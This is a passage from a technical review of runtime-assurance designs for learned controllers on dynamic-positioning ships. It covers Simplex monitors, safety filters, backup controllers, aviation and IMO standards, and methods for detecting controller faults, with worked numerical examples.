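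The safety proof shows that the system always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one and the monitor only replaces it with another safe plan. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In one simulation, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle. The neural networks caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly, but with the monitor, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

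Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller never loses control unnecessarily, provided that its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Without this second result, a monitor that rejected every plan would count as a success.

The method is harder to apply to a ship than to a car. A plan has to be safe forever, and in the basic version the system repeats the last command once the plan runs out. A car can end its plan parked at the side of the road, but a ship that keeps repeating one thruster command will drift away when the wind or current changes. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a plan could instead end in a region where a proven stable controller takes over. On a DP ship, that would probably be a conventional controller, which engineers would still have to verify, but only for a small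 region around the target.

### Changing the command instead of the controller

A filter leaves the learned controller in charge and alters its commands only as much as necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common type, the active set invariance filter. It uses a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its boundary. In each cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem:

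choose the u closest to u_learned, such that dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

Here u_learned is the learned controller's command and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition lets the ship approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall further.

For the ship moving outward, h = 2·a_b·(L − p) − v², and the condition becomes a limit on outward acceleration:

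u ≤ α·h/(2·v) − a_b

Suppose the ship is 6 metres out and moving outward at 0.4 m/s, with the same 10-metre limit and a_b = 0.05. Then h is 0.24, and with α = 0.1 the filter allows an outward acceleration of at most −0.02 m/s². If the learned controller commands 0.02 m/s² outward, the filter changes this to braking at 0.02 m/s². A Simplex monitor with no delay would let the original command through, because the ship could still stop at 7.6 metres, but the ship would eventually have to brake at the full 0.05 m/s². A larger α makes the filter act later and more abruptly.

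Hobbs and colleagues say that such filters eliminate chatter because their output varies smoothly. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, causing heavy wear on the machinery. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth in a mathematical model may still react to noisy measurements. Jäger and colleagues also point out that for some systems the optimisation is hard to finish within a guaranteed time, and that a badly posed problem may have no solution.

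A designer can also blend the two controllers, gradually giving the backup more weight near the boundary, but their commands can cancel out. If the learned controller commands 300 kN to the east and the conventional one commands 300 kN to the west, an equal blend gives no thrust and the ship drifts.

### Choosing among several backups

Jäger and colleagues also use switching, but with more than one backup. A cautious backup may be able to recover from a wider range of states, while a faster one gets the system back on course sooner. The monitor lets the learned controller continue if any backup could recover from the state the system is heading for. After a takeover, the monitor can change to a faster backup once it is sure to succeed.

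They also calculate separate recoverable sets for different conditions. Their test vehicle was a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path, and the sets depended on how sharply the path curved. During operation, the monitor uses only the sets that match the path ahead. A ship's monitor could similarly use sets for different ranges of current, instead of always assuming the strongest current on record.

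To test the design, Jäger and colleagues reversed the steering of the active controller. The monitor predicted the robot's state a set time ahead and switched if none of the backups could recover from that state. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path for each look-ahead time. The middle column covers one circular path, and the last column covers circles of three sizes.

| Look-ahead | Simulation with the model used in the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
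|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05 seconds** | 0.98 m | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| **0.25 seconds** | Not tested | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| **0.5 seconds** | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.1 m |
| **0.75 seconds** | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A look-ahead of one control cycle was enough in theory, and 4,000 simulated runs with the matching model stayed within the limit. With the same setting, the real robot went past the limit by more than 10 metres. The proof was correct but left out wheel slip and the time the motors needed to respond. A DP ship's thrusters also respond slowly, so a monitor whose model of the ship left out that delay would have the same problem.

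A neural network trained on human driving then drove the robot along a city route, with the look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds. The backups intervened about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. These results are weaker evidence than the tests with reversed steering, because there were only three runs and the network was evidently good at the task.

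Having two backups gave the untrusted controller only slightly more freedom. In the matched simulations, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the monitor took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with the individual backups. But at a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the real robot stayed within the 1-metre limit with either backup alone and exceeded it three times with both. Jäger and colleagues attribute these failures to direct switches to the faster backup. For a DP ship, one well-tested backup therefore seems a better start than two.

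The robot also needed only two numbers to describe its error (its distance from the path and its heading). A ship needs at least six: a position and speed for each of surge, sway and yaw. The proof for each of the robot's backups took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and Jäger and colleagues list larger systems as future work.

### A guarantee of reaching the goal

A controller can keep a system within its limits without getting the job done. For example, a ship that stops 9 metres from its target and stays there is within a 10-metre limit, but its crew can't work. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses the need to reach the goal. It starts with a fallback controller that provably brings the system to a goal and keeps it there, though perhaps slowly or wastefully, and adds a learned controller to improve performance.

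CALF-Wrapper, a program by Malaniya and colleagues, chooses between the learned controller and a conventional fallback at every step. The choice depends on a random number and on the critic, a second network from the learned controller's training that estimates how much reward the system will collect from its current state. Engineers can adjust how much freedom the learned controller gets. The program needs no model of the system during operation and solves no optimisation problem. Malaniya and colleagues prove that the combination reaches the goal and stays there if the fallback does, and they tested it in four simulated control tasks.

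CALF-Wrapper doesn't detect or prevent limit violations. The proof gives probabilities for how far the system might stray and how long it might take to settle, but a ship could still pull on a diver's umbilical before returning to its target. The wrapper would therefore also need a Simplex monitor or a filter. Inside the limits, it could help when a learned controller is safe but never quite reaches the target, which a Simplex monitor doesn't correct.

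Newer designs still build on Simplex. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) plan a research programme for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. They put a Simplex layer underneath everything else.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of design, ASTM International's F3269. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. It was meant to help applicants show an aviation authority that a monitor and backup would keep a complex function within safe limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft and say it is based on Simplex.

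The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from its title. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. The function can also be an off-the-shelf product not developed to traditional aerospace standards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the revision allows filters as well as switches. The standard also allows several recovery functions, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid other aircraft.

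Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the thinking behind the revision, include people from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, so both regulators and manufacturers took part in the discussion. The IMO's DP circulars offer no comparable route. A shipowner who wanted to use a learned controller could use the structure of F3269 to support a request for an exemption, but would still have to persuade the flag state that a method written for aircraft suits a ship.

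## Which DP requirements carry over to such a pair?

Most DP requirements for standby equipment also suit a learned controller with a conventional backup, and engineers have already met several of them. The two controllers need separate computing and power, and a failure in one should not spread to the other. The backup needs live data to take over smoothly. The crew needs an alarm if the backup isn't ready, and the system must continuously check whether the backup could cope if it took over immediately.

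An experiment from the Sant'Anna school in Pisa bears on most of these requirements. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put a neural network and its conventional backup on a single chip and tested the pair on two machines.

### Two domains on one chip

A hypervisor, a small layer of software that runs directly on the hardware, divides the chip into two domains, each with its own operating system, memory and processor cores. The network runs in one domain under Linux, whose timing is hard to predict and whose large body of code gives attackers more to exploit. The other, safe domain holds the monitor and the conventional controller, and only it can command the motors. Three of the seven authors are affiliated with Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor, so they have an interest in its success.

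The first machine was a rotary inverted pendulum. The controller uses a motor to turn a horizontal arm so that a pole on the end of the arm stays balanced upright. The safe domain measures the angles and speeds of the arm and pole, sends these four numbers to the network and reads back a motor command. The conventional controller multiplies the four errors by fixed gains.

To decide who is in control, the monitor calculates an instability index every 2 milliseconds:

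index = xᵀ·P·x

Here x holds the four errors, and P is a fixed matrix that Nesti and colleagues chose so that the backup can recover from any state with an index below 1. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network once the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the errors, the errors must first shrink to about a third of their size at the boundary. The monitor also checks that the network's latest command is fresh, so the backup can take over if Linux misses a deadline.

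Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could put the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this out to save computing time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable set is cautious, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. They also simulated the backup from points on the boundary of that set, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. They acknowledge that sampling can't prove it always will.

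In the run they publish, a hard push sends the pendulum towards instability under the network. The backup takes over, brings the pole back and returns control. They don't give a success rate over many pushes, but they do give timings for 10,000 samples:

| Step | Longest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| **Reading the sensors** | 2.4 |
| **Calculating the instability index** | 0.4 |
| **Deciding which controller is in command** | 3.1 |
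| **Sending the state to the network and getting a command back** | 3,976 |

The monitor needs almost no time, but the network's slowest response took 99.4% of the 4,000 microseconds available. At one sample per control cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run might well include a missed deadline, which the backup is also there to handle.

The second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. A laser scanner in the safe domain measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in three directions, ten times a second, and the network turned those distances into a speed and a turning rate. The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and an obstacle in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone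 stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

Nesti and colleagues tried to make this fail in several ways. When they commanded the rover to drive at a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, it slowed in stages and stopped short. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyber-attack. The rover weaved between the walls, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, but the speed limits kept it under control and it finished the course.

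The side zones had smaller safety margins than the front ones because the corridor was only two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. These margins were good enough at the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, but the test at top speed covered only obstacles ahead.

The rover's backup can only slow down or stop, which isn't enough for a ship in a current. The pendulum is the closer model for DP, since its backup has to keep balancing the pole.

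### Would one chip satisfy class 2 or class 3?

A class 2 ship needs at least two computers, and the two domains would count as one computer. If the chip or its power supply failed, both controllers would stop, and a fault in the hypervisor could also stop both.

Nesti and colleagues chose one chip because small robots have little room, weight or power to spare, and they note that other designs put the two controllers on separate hardware. A ship has room for a second computer. Its owner could also install two of the chips, each running a learned and a conventional controller. The hypervisor would then protect the ship from the network's software faults, and the second chip would protect it from hardware failures. Both chips would still run the same hypervisor, so a bug in it could affect both.

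For class 3, the ship would also need a computer in a separate room, because a single chip can only be in one room. Class 3 ships already have this backup computer, and it could run just the conventional controller.

The Pisa design does better on the rule that a failure in one system should not spread to another. On the rover, the two sides exchange data through two one-way buffers. The learned side can write to one and read from the other, and has no other route to the motors. The hypervisor also reserves memory capacity for each side, so heavy use by the learned side shouldn't slow down the backup. On the *Bibby Topaz*, by contrast, a faulty module could block the line that every computer needed to reach the thrusters.

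The experiments hardly tested this isolation, however. In the imitation attack, the team multiplied the network's output through a channel they had built for the purpose, and they admit that this might not be a proper cyber-attack. It showed that the monitor can handle bad commands from the learned side, but left open whether an intruder who controlled that side could reach the safe one.

### Live data and a smooth takeover

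The pendulum's conventional controller is a hot standby in the DP sense, because it reads the sensors and calculates a command every 4 milliseconds even when the network is in control. The rover has some sensor diversity, because only its learned side uses the camera and the monitor relies on the laser scanner. A misleading image can't cause errors in both. A ship could do the same by giving a learned controller extra cameras or radar while the conventional one uses only established position references.

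The pendulum is a poor test of smooth takeover because its backup controller has no memory. The backup needs only the latest angles and speeds, so it requires no preparation before a switch, whereas a DP controller needs its estimate of wind and current.

A ship simulation shows how much the preparation matters. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) combine a learned controller with an observer, a separate algorithm that continuously estimates the force from the environment. With their settings and a steady force, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly as follows:

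error after t seconds = starting error × e^(−0.1·t)

If the observer started from zero at the moment of a takeover, its estimate of the force would still be 37% too low after 10 seconds. For a ship on which the current exerts 200 kN, the error would be 74 kN. Running the observer all the time avoids this error.

### Is the backup ready?

Nesti and colleagues describe no equivalent of the DP alarm for a standby that isn't ready. Their monitor checks instead whether the learned controller is still delivering fresh commands. The monitor runs in the safe domain, so it would also freeze if that domain froze.

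The Black-Box Simplex design described earlier comes closer to meeting the DP rule, because a frozen or malfunctioning backup would soon stop producing plans that pass the monitor's checks. The designers would only need to add an alarm triggered by repeated failures.

A conventional DP controller doesn't normally produce such plans, but it does have a model of the ship, and the monitor could test that. Suppose the backup believes the current is pushing with 200 kN when the real force is 300 kN. On a 10,000-tonne ship, the missing 100 kN causes an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s². If the backup predicts the ship's position 20 seconds ahead, using the thrust that the learned controller actually orders, the prediction will be wrong by:

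½ × 0.01 × 20² = 2 metres

An alarm set at 1.5 metres would reveal the bad estimate while the learned controller was still holding position. Without it, the crew would find out only after the backup took over. The alarm would also reveal a backup that was still calculating commands every cycle but using stale data, which a simple "computer running" signal would not detect.

### Consequence analysis for a lost controller

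A Simplex monitor makes the same kind of check as DP consequence analysis, with the loss of the learned controller as the assumed failure:

| | DP consequence analysis | Check on the backup controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumed failure** | One group of thrusters stops | The learned controller gives the worst possible command until the monitor switches |
| **What remains** | The same controller with fewer thrusters | The conventional controller with every thruster |
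| **Test** | Is there enough thrust to balance wind and current? | Will the ship stay within its position limit? |
| **If the test fails** | Alarm, and the crew stops the work | The backup takes over now, or the crew stops the work |

The second test has to include motion, because a ship can have ample thrust and still travel too far before it stops. Take the same ship with 500 kN of thrust in any direction, at rest on its target. A faulty learned controller pushes at full power in the direction of the current for 8 seconds, and then the backup pushes back with everything it has. The table uses the excursion formula from the previous section:

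| Wind and current | Thrust to spare | Excursion |
|---|---|---|
| **0 kN** | 500 kN | 3.2 m |
| **100 kN** | 400 kN | 4.8 m |
| **200 kN** | 300 kN | 7.5 m |
| **300 kN** | 200 kN | 13 m |
| **400 kN** | 100 kN | 29 m |

Every row would pass a simple comparison of thrust. But with a 10-metre limit, the ship is unsafe under the learned controller once the environmental force exceeds about 260 kN. The crew could then hand over to the conventional controller in good time, much as they would stop a dive when consequence analysis showed too little thrust. They could switch back in calmer weather.

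Vaaler and colleagues built a similar check into their simulated ship, a 1:70 replica of a supply vessel. Their predictive safety filter looks 25 seconds ahead in 50 steps and solves this problem each time the network proposes a command:

choose the u₀ closest to u_learned, such that a safe path x₀, x₁, …, x₅₀ exists and x₅₀ is in X_f

Here u₀ is the command sent to the ship, and the states x₀ to x₅₀ describe the ship's predicted path. Every state must be within the speed limits and at a safe distance from obstacles. X_f is a set of final states from which a known conventional control law can keep the ship safe indefinitely. If the network's command allows such a path, the filter does not change the command.

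The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests. Vaaler and colleagues let the software break the safety limits at a penalty, because otherwise it might find no solution. They calculated X_f for a simplified linear model and recommend further checks on the full model. The filter also assumes that nearby ships keep a constant speed and course. It assumes that the ship's machinery is working, too, so a DP ship would still need ordinary consequence analysis.

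### When the backup may use learned outputs

Designers usually forbid the safe side from using anything the learned side produces. This protects the backup but can make it needlessly cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Lui Sha and colleagues examine when designers can relax the ban.

Their example is a self-driving car. The learned side detects obstacles and drives, while the safe side uses a laser scanner and a simple geometric algorithm that provably detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned side misses an obstacle, the safe side brakes. But the simple algorithm can't recognise lanes, so it also brakes for objects beside the road or in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues so let it use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes,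 and ignores the rest.

They represent the software as a diagram of functions joined by arrows, where an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread that way. The safe side guards one learned function, in this case obstacle detection. The rule for using any other learned output depends on its position in the diagram:

| Position of the learned output | May the safe side use it? | Reason |
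|---|---|---|
| **No path to or from the guarded function** | Yes | A fault in the guarded function can't reach the safe side through it |
| **Feeds the guarded function** | No | One fault could mislead both sides |
| **Depends on the guarded function** | Not in this version | It would create a loop, which the proof doesn't cover |

Under the theorem, if obstacle detection fails and lane detection is correct, the combined system is as safe as it was without the lane data. The theorem applies when the diagram has no loops and all its paths end at a single point, such as the planner. For the car, the guarantee also requires working sensors, stationary obstacles and a speed low enough for the car to stop.

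If both learned functions fail together, the lane data make things worse. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so when nothing guards against it, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safe side. When both faults are present, the chance of a system failure is:

no safe side: f₁ + f₂ − f₁·f₂

safe side without lane data: f₁

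safe side with lane data: f₁ + f₂·f₃ − f₁·f₂·f₃

With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 90%, 50% and 70%. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. That seems reasonable if both faults rarely occur together. But in their test, both outputs came from one driving network trained end to end. Outputs that are separate in the diagram can still fail together, for example if heavy rain causes errors in both.

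They tested the idea in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. To create a fault, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane | Average time for completed runs near the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network alone** | Collided every time | Completed 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
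| **With a safe side** | Always stopped, no collisions | Completed 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| **With a safe side that uses lane data** | Always stopped, no collisions | Completed 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The gain from one completed run to seven is large, but ten runs is a small sample and the roads had no other traffic. The design also has a link in the opposite direction, through which the safe side can report which limit a command has broken and request another command before overriding it. In a second simulator, this link let the car get past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. The two links have not yet worked together in one vehicle.

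The rule about position in the diagram is useful for DP. If the learned controller relies on a network's estimate of the current, the conventional backup shouldn't use that estimate, because one bad estimate could send both controllers the wrong way. The backup could perhaps use a network that recognises approaching ships on camera, if the learned controller doesn't depend on that information.

### Commercial systems

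Companies already back up learned controllers with conventional systems, mostly where a fault leaves plenty of time to react. In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. It chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time, and the companies designed the switch to be smooth. They reported average energy savings of about 30%. In later trials with the building-equipment company Trane, learned control saved about 9% and 13% at two other sites.

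The Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant with a learned controller for 35 days in early 2022. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because the existing automatic methods couldn't manage the process. The plant adopted the learned controller for regular use in 2023. The natural fallback here is a human operator, whom DP rules would accept only as a further layer behind automatic redundancy.

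The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a current car, is closer to the arrangement proposed for ships. Its NVIDIA software runs two driving systems in parallel. A neural network trained end to end does most of the driving, and a classical system provides a safety check. Unlike a cooling plant, a car allows only seconds or less for a takeover, but it can usually brake to a stop instead.

### Learned control of ships

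Research on learned ship control has gone further with collision avoidance than with DP. In Krasowski and Althoff (2024), *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, the network can choose only from actions that a separate program has already verified. The program encodes the international collision rules in formal logic, so it can check, for example, whether a vessel gives way when it should.

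If the other vessel breaks the rules and makes a collision likely, an emergency controller takes over and attempts a last-minute manoeuvre. In simulated encounters, the protected network always followed the formalised rules and never collided. Trained networks without the verified list often broke the rules and collided, including some whose training reward reflected the rules.

These results cover two powered vessels on the open sea, with no fixed obstacles and perfect knowledge of the other vessel's position and speed. They are limited to two vessels partly because, with three, the law can require a ship to hold its course for one and turn away from another, and it provides no way to resolve the conflict. The ship model also leaves out wind and current, which a DP controller must account for.

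The simulated supply ship of Vaaler and colleagues faces a current that can reach about 20% of its top speed and a disturbing force that can reach about 20% of its maximum forward thrust. The network controls only forward thrust and turning, so the ship can follow a route but can't push sideways to hold a position. The filter also penalizes slowing down much more than turning, to encourage the ship to steer around hazards. That suits a ship under way, but a DP ship usually has to keep its heading as well as its position.

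The sea tests by Øvereng et al. and Martinsen et al. are still the most relevant to DP, but they didn't show that a conventional controller could take over during a fault. The takeover experiments used pendulums, robots and simulations. Testing a takeover at sea with a scale model would probably be the most useful next step, and it wouldn't need a large ship or divers.

### What the IMO asks of autonomous ships

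In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first rules for ships that can operate with little or no crew, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026, is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships. A mandatory version is planned by July 2030 and would come into force in 2032, according to the timetable in the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

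The code can apply to a single autonomous function on a ship with a full crew. But under the code, more automation alone doesn't make a ship autonomous, because the technology has to support or replace work that the crew would otherwise do. The code might therefore not cover a learned DP controller supervised by a DP operator, but it still shows what the IMO now expects of a backup.

The code's central idea is the fallback state, a preplanned condition that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope (the limits of safe operation). The plan has to cover how the ship enters this state, stays there safely and recovers. If one system is faulty but the ship can still work within its envelope, the code treats this as a degraded state rather than a fallback. Similarly, a DP ship may keep its position after losing a thruster.

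| | DP circular (2017) | Autonomous ship code (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures to plan for** | Single failures, according to class | Single failures, and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once |
| **Number of backups** | Fixed by class | Depends on the risk, with several independent fallback states if necessary |
| **Alarms** | A computer fails or isn't ready | The ship loses redundancy, enters a fallback state or is unable to enter one |
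| **Fire** | Class 3 ships hold position after losing a compartment | The ship stays under control or enters a fallback state |
| **Manual control** | Joystick and levers | An override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls |

The new code goes further than the DP circular on design mistakes. It calls for redundant subsystems that keep a function running even after "systemic or systematic failures", which include flaws in a system's structure and errors caused by poor working methods. This provision favours a conventional backup over a second copy of the network.

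Software updates that may affect a system's stability can require an additional survey, and a retrained network might well count as such an update. If it does, the owner would lose part of the advantage of verifying only the monitor and the backup. For the first approval, the code calls for tests of the fallback states, and simulation can't replace full-scale trials.

The fallback state depends on the job. A cargo ship in open water might slow down or anchor, but a diving ship would have to hold position under its conventional controller until the divers were back in the bell. The IMO also expects each autonomous system to detect whether it is still operating in the conditions it was designed for, but the code doesn't specify how.

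## Can a monitor tell that the learned controller has gone wrong?

A monitor can often detect that the ship is heading into danger, but detecting a wrong command by monitoring the learned controller itself is much harder. DP systems detect broken equipment, but a neural network can give a bad command when all the equipment is working.

Most DP failure detection compares one signal with another. If a computer stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, the standby takes over. If one gyrocompass reading differs from two others, the software rejects it. If a thruster is ordered to produce 300 kN but produces only 100, its feedback signal shows the fault. Hobbs and colleagues list similar checks for runtime assurance, including "reasonableness checks" that incoming data fall within a plausible range.

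A learned controller can pass all of these checks while driving the ship off position. Suppose a current pushes the ship east with 200 kN, and the network orders 300 kN to the east when it should order 200 kN to the west. The command arrives on time and is within the thrusters' range. The thrusters deliver the ordered thrust, so their feedback matches the command, and a second copy of the network would give the same command. The estimator also uses the ordered thrust, so it correctly predicts that the ship will accelerate east. A 10,000-tonne ship would be 10 metres off position in 20 seconds.

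Many networks produce a confidence score for each output, but Nesti and colleagues point out that tiny, deliberate changes to an input can cause a wrong output with a very high score. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's strong benchmark performance doesn't establish that the whole system will fail safely in unfamiliar conditions.

### Why disagreement proves little

A monitor can compare the two controllers' commands because the conventional one is already running. A difference doesn't necessarily mean a fault, though, since the owner installed the learned controller to act differently. In the underwater robot simulation by Wen and colleagues, the network settled in 11% of the time that the PID design needed, which required different thrust commands.

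Suppose the conventional controller orders 250 kN to the west and the learned one orders 150 kN. The learned controller may be responding correctly to a weakening current, or it may be making a mistake. The difference is 100 kN either way, so a monitor can't use it to tell the two cases apart. An alarm set at 50 kN would sound whenever the learned controller did its job well, and one set at 400 kN would miss many real errors.

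A lasting disagreement is more informative. If a ship stays still for several minutes, its average thrust must balance the wind and current, whichever controller is in command. So if the two controllers' average commands differ by 100 kN for that long, at least one is wrong. But if the ship is holding position under the learned controller, the conventional one is probably the wrong one. If the ship is moving out of position, the position references already show that.

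### Watching the ship

The simplest alternative is to monitor the ship's physical state instead of the controller. The Simplex monitor does this by checking whether the backup could still recover the ship. It doesn't need to distinguish between poor training data, a software bug and an intruder, because any of them would move the ship towards its limit.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the strongest evidence for this approach. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

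The system does not need to identify why the pilot is failing, because its prediction is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. In the 2016 incident over Arizona, the student's aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, and the system took over at about the time of the third call.

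Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the developers, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are probably out of date. The laboratory also says that collisions with the ground by aircraft under control cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of them.

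More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

The F-16 is a favourable case, though, because the ground is fixed and already mapped, and engineers know very well how the aircraft responds to a pull-up. A ship's monitor has to allow for wind and current that change while the backup is slowing the ship.

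Monitors that wait for visible symptoms instead of predicting failure do worse. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by large neural networks. One monitor counted how long it had been since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between checks. It caught 88% of failed runs with one of the two networks and only 52% with the other, but with both, its alarm came on average at about step 133 of 220.

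The alarms often came too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulation of each failed run at many earlier points and let the robot continue, to find the last point at which it still had a fair chance of success. Each monitor they tested raised its alarm after that point in more than half of the runs where they could make the comparison. Alarms raised at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable failures with one of the networks, so the monitors were late partly because these failures became irreversible early.

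### When the sensors or the model are wrong

The main objection to monitoring the state is that the monitor depends entirely on its sensors. An F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how one fault can deprive a pilot of both information and protection against mistakes.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as it entered cloud. The pilot's main horizon display kept responding to the controls but showed the wrong angle, without any warning. The same power loss disabled Auto GCAS. The standby display disagreed with the main one, and the pilot couldn't tell which way was up. He ejected 710 feet above the ground and suffered minor injuries. The $29 million aircraft was a total loss.

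The pilot had trained for instruments that freeze or fail, but never for one that keeps running and gives wrong readings. Auto GCAS at least reported its own failure. It is required not to take over when a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That rule is sensible, but it means a sensor failure can leave the pilot without protection when it is most needed.

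On a DP ship, false satellite signals could mislead the monitor without disabling it, because the ship would still appear to be on target. The owner could reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own power supply and at least one type of position reference that the learned controller doesn't use.

The monitor's model can be wrong too. Suppose it uses a braking thrust of 500 kN, but the thrusters can produce only 400. A 10,000-tonne ship moving outward at 0.5 m/s would need 3.1 metres to stop instead of 2.5. With a 10-metre limit, the monitor would switch to the conventional controller at 7.5 metres and the ship would stop at 10.6. The wheeled robot tested by Jäger and colleagues went past its limit for a similar reason.

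One remedy is to test the safety proof while the system is running. Some designers train a network to produce a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is supposed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. If the real system stops behaving as the certificate requires, the proof no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence of this and sounds an alarm when there is enough. If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm is:

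by step t: at most α·a^(−(K − t))

over the whole run of K steps: at most α

Designers choose α and a, where a is at least 1. With α = 5%, a = 1.01 and 200 steps, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps is at most 1.8%. Increasing a makes early false alarms rarer but presumably slows detection early in the run.

A limit on false alarms over the whole run is much more useful than a limit for each check. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 checks would almost certainly produce at least one. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also sets a whole-run limit, for certificates whose value should fall on average as the system operates.

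Neither limit on false alarms ensures that the monitor will catch real failures, because a monitor that never sounded an alarm would satisfy both. The supermartingale work treats accuracy separately from the guarantee, as something to measure in experiments.

### Comparing the input with the training data

A monitor could act earlier if it recognised conditions that the network had never met in training. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. A simple version measures how far each input is from its training average, in standard deviations, and combines the results:

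distance = √( ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … )

Here x is the current value of an input, μ its average in training and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a network trained on currents that averaged 1 knot, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that changed by 0 knots per hour on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The tide then turns quickly. The current is 1.1 knots but is changing by 1.2 knots per hour:

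speed alone: 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.3

speed and rate of change: √(0.3² + 6²) = 6.0

The second monitor would raise an alarm well before the ship left its position, but the first would miss the problem because its designers hadn't thought to include the rate of change. A designer who knew that fast-changing currents were dangerous would probably also have put them in the training data, so the method is weakest against conditions that nobody considered.

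More elaborate detectors also use the controller's commands. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one that compares how likely each change in the system after a command is with how likely the reverse change is. The idea is that unfamiliar conditions should disturb the usual difference between the two. In a strict test with ten separately trained controllers for each environment, the comparison did not improve detection.

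The strict test compared abnormal moments with normal ones from the same stage of a run. A looser pilot test compared moments within a single run, which would have made the gain from including the commands look about ten times larger.

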